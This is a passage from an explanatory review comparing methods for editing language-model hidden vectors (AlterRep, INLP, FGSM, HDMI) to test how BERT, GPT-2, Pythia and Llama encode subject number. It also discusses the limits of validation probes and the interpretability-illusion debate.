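The version that Canby and colleagues published in December 2025 concludes that nonlinear interventions are "almost always more reliable" than linear ones. The BERT figures did not change. The stronger conclusion comes from four additional models, all of the GPT type. The current reliability scores for the last layer are:

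| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| INLP removal | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| R-LACE removal | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.63 | – | – |
| FGSM | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Two other gradient methods scored about the same as FGSM, though Canby and colleagues ran them only on the three smaller models. Across all layers of all five models, AlterRep beat the gradient methods only in the last three layers of BERT.

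Reflection also performed worse than plain INLP removal in all three Pythia models, and much worse in the two larger ones, so its clear advantage in BERT does not hold across models.

Canby and colleagues suggest that models may encode number non-linearly, particularly in the middle layers, where the vector still has to pass through many non-linear steps before the output. At the last layer only a linear step remains, so the model has to make the relevant information linearly available there. They acknowledge that GPT-2 doesn't fit this account, since AlterRep and INLP both became much less reliable in its last layer.

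The low scores may also arise because the vectors are off-centre. Suppose singular subjects have a coordinate of 10 on the number direction and plural ones 14, so the boundary is at 12. Removal sets every coordinate to 0, so a validation probe would confidently classify all of these vectors as singular, and the completeness of removal would be close to zero. AlterRep at α = 1 could make a plural subject singular but not the reverse, because it ignores the intercept. Subtracting the mean first would fix both methods. Canby and colleagues' formulas don't include this step, so some of the low scores may reflect its omission rather than a non-linear encoding. Gradient methods don't have this problem because they use the probe's output, including the intercept.

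### Pushing towards the target word

Khorasani and colleagues edit the hidden vector without a probe. The experimenter chooses two words, such as "is" and "are". Hidden-state driven margin intervention (HDMI), their method, then moves the vector in the direction that most increases the score of "are" minus the score of "is".

In the last layer this is very simple. A word's score is the dot product of the hidden vector with a fixed vector for that word, plus a constant. If u₁ is the vector for "are" and u₂ the one for "is", the best direction is always u₁ − u₂, whatever the sentence. The 30 steps of size 1 in the published settings therefore add up to

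h + 30(u₁ − u₂)

This is a translation, which moves every vector by the same amount in the same direction. Lowering the old word's score is an important part of it. When Khorasani and colleagues only raised the new word's score in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, completeness fell from 0.94 to 0.74 and selectivity hardly changed.

They scored the methods in the same way as Canby and colleagues. These are the results on the natural Wikipedia sentences:

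| Model | Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| | AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| | FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-70M | HDMI | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| | AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| | FGSM | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

AlterRep changed the target concept slightly more fully than HDMI did in both models, but it did worse overall because it disturbed the nearby noun more. The settings may partly explain this. Khorasani and colleagues tried only two values of α, 0.1 and 0.5, and used 32 INLP directions, four times as many as in the relative-clause experiments. Those directions make up 6% of the space in Pythia-70M, and a smaller subspace might have preserved more of the other information.

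FGSM did far worse here than in the GPT-type models that Canby and colleagues tested. Khorasani and colleagues attribute the uneven results of all the probe-based methods to the quality of the editing probes.

They also tested the methods on CausalGym, a collection of suites that each contain pairs of sentences differing in one grammatical feature. HDMI had the best score or tied for it on most of the suites. On one of the filler-gap suites in Llama, FGSM scored 0.96, AlterRep 0.68 and HDMI 0.63. AlterRep's three scores on this suite are the same to four decimals in Pythia-70M, which would be a strange coincidence in two such different models. The paper also prints two different sets of scores for another gradient method on the Wikipedia sentences. Small differences in its tables are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

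Selectivity is a weak test in these suites. The concept to preserve is the type of the most recent preposition, such as "of" or "in". For agreement across an object relative clause, all four methods have a selectivity of 1.0000 in both models. The sentences in that suite probably contain no preposition, so the validation probe learned to give the same answer every time. If so, AlterRep's reliability of 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Pythia-70M shows only that it changed the subject's number.

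In the gender suite for Pythia-70M, AlterRep's completeness is exactly 0.5000, while both gradient methods score 1. An off-centre boundary could cause the validation probe to assign every edited vector to the same gender. Half of the edits would then succeed, because each pair of sentences supplies one edit in each direction.

### Can a method that optimises the word test the concept?

HDMI is designed to make the target word more probable, so a change in the verb isn't evidence about how the model chooses verbs. In "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy", it would raise the probability of "are" even in a model with no representation of clauses. AlterRep finds its directions from sentences labelled for clause boundaries, without reference to "is" or "are", so its method doesn't guarantee that the verb will change.

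Khorasani and colleagues evaluate HDMI only with validation probes and don't use the verb as evidence. Their results concern the opposite inference, from the verb to the subject's number. Moving a vector towards "are" also makes a probe classify the subject as plural. This is useful to know, but unsurprising in the last layer, where the subject's number and the choice of verb form are nearly the same thing.

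Their objection to probes has some merit, though, because a probe's boundary may not match how the model separates singular from plural. If it doesn't, a small reported effect may result from a poor direction. HDMI avoids this problem by relying on the model's own output, but this assumes what the experiment was supposed to find out.

A compromise would be to choose the direction using one consequence of the concept and test it using another. An experimenter could edit an early layer to shift the model's prediction from "is" towards "are", then check whether the model also gives "themselves" a higher probability than "itself" later in the sentence. The text would have to stay the same in both conditions so that the model couldn't copy the number of the new verb. If the predicted pronoun also changed, the edit would probably have changed a shared representation of number rather than only the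 score of one word.

### What validation probes can miss

Both papers measure preservation for only one concept at a time. A selectivity of 0.72 for the nearby noun doesn't measure whether the edit also changed tense, word meaning or the position of a clause boundary. Canby and colleagues deliberately chose a simple task with two binary concepts. Their definition of selectivity allows for more concepts by averaging over them, but an average could hide a change in the one concept that matters. For relative clauses, the most important concept to preserve is the number of the subject, and neither paper tests this combination.

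Validation probes also never train on edited vectors, because they stand in for a model that stays frozen during the probing experiment. The model can't learn to recover a concept from edited vectors, so a probe that had adapted to them would be a poor substitute. Earlier critics of removal usually asked whether a newly trained classifier could recover the concept, which matters when the aim is to hide someone's gender from a future classifier.

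A validation probe can give a confident prediction for a vector unlike any in its training data, as the intercept example shows, and the model may treat the same vector differently. A high completeness score therefore shows that other classifiers agree with the editing probe, but not that the later layers use the same information. Canby and colleagues present the scores as a prerequisite for conclusions about the model, whose behaviour must still be measured.

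The type of validation probe also matters. A linear validation probe for subject number is likely to find nearly the same directions as the linear probes that guided the reflection, so it will tend to confirm the edit. Small neural networks are a more independent check for AlterRep, but they might favour the gradient methods, which use the same kind of network. Canby and colleagues used neural networks for their main results, then repeated them with linear probes for BERT and Pythia-160M. The methods ranked very similarly, but AlterRep's selectivity in BERT was lower with linear probes, so its lead in the last layers shrank. The removal methods also looked more complete and less selective with linear probes.

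### Waking an idle pathway

An edit could still mislead even if it changes the verb, passes the validation probes and leaves the nearby noun alone. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that an edit within a subspace can activate a normally dormant pathway that makes the model behave as if a concept had changed. The information that the experimenter meant to change may have no effect on the output.

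An example with two-number vectors shows how this could happen. Let the first number be 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and suppose that later layers do not use it. The second number is 0 in every vector the model actually produces, but a positive value would cause later layers to make "are" more likely. Replacing the coordinate of a singular vector, (−1, 0), along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with that of a plural vector, (1, 0), gives (0, 1). The second number is now positive, so "are" becomes more likely, even though the first number has no effect on the model's output.

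Reflecting (−1, 0) along the same diagonal also gives (0, 1), so reflection alone doesn't prevent the problem. AlterRep avoids it here because it gets its directions from probes. A probe's weights are normally a weighted sum of the training vectors, and the second number is 0 in all of them. The probe therefore finds (1, 0), and the reflection gives (1, 0), an ordinary plural vector that leaves the verb unchanged. Distributed alignment search trains on the output, which favours the diagonal because the diagonal changes the verb. HDMI would change only the second number, and a validation probe would catch this because the first number would still indicate a singular subject. HDMI's high completeness on real sentences is evidence that it also changes the part of the representation that marks the subject as singular or plural.

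AlterRep loses its protection in two situations. The first is when the vectors are not centred. A probe can then use a number that is the same in every vector in place of an intercept, and the reflection moves vectors along a direction in which real ones never vary. The second is when α is large. For example, a unit in a later layer might become active only when a vector's first number exceeds 3. No real vector activates the unit, and neither does an exact reflection, but at α = 4 the first number reaches 4 and the unit becomes active.

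The relative-clause experiments used α = 4, so this second possibility remains open, though their control sentences narrow it. An idle pathway that led directly to "are" should also have caused errors in simple sentences such as "The officer [MASK] nice", but neither counterfactual had a significant effect there. The controls can't rule out a pathway that affects only which of two nouns the verb agrees with.

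Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the technical definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They also argue that the illusions Makelov and colleagues found in practice were artifacts of how those edits were trained and evaluated. The debate concerns methods that swap coordinates between real sentences, but the point about the definition also applies to reflection. Nearly every probe direction has some part that later layers ignore, so finding such a part isn't enough to dismiss a result.

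Makelov and colleagues ask what further evidence would show that a subspace is the right one, and they don't reject subspace edits in general. For reflection, an experimenter could train the probes only on directions along which real vectors vary substantially, and keep each new coordinate within the range found in real vectors of the chosen class. If reflection still affected the verb under both restrictions, the effect would be hard to attribute to an idle pathway.
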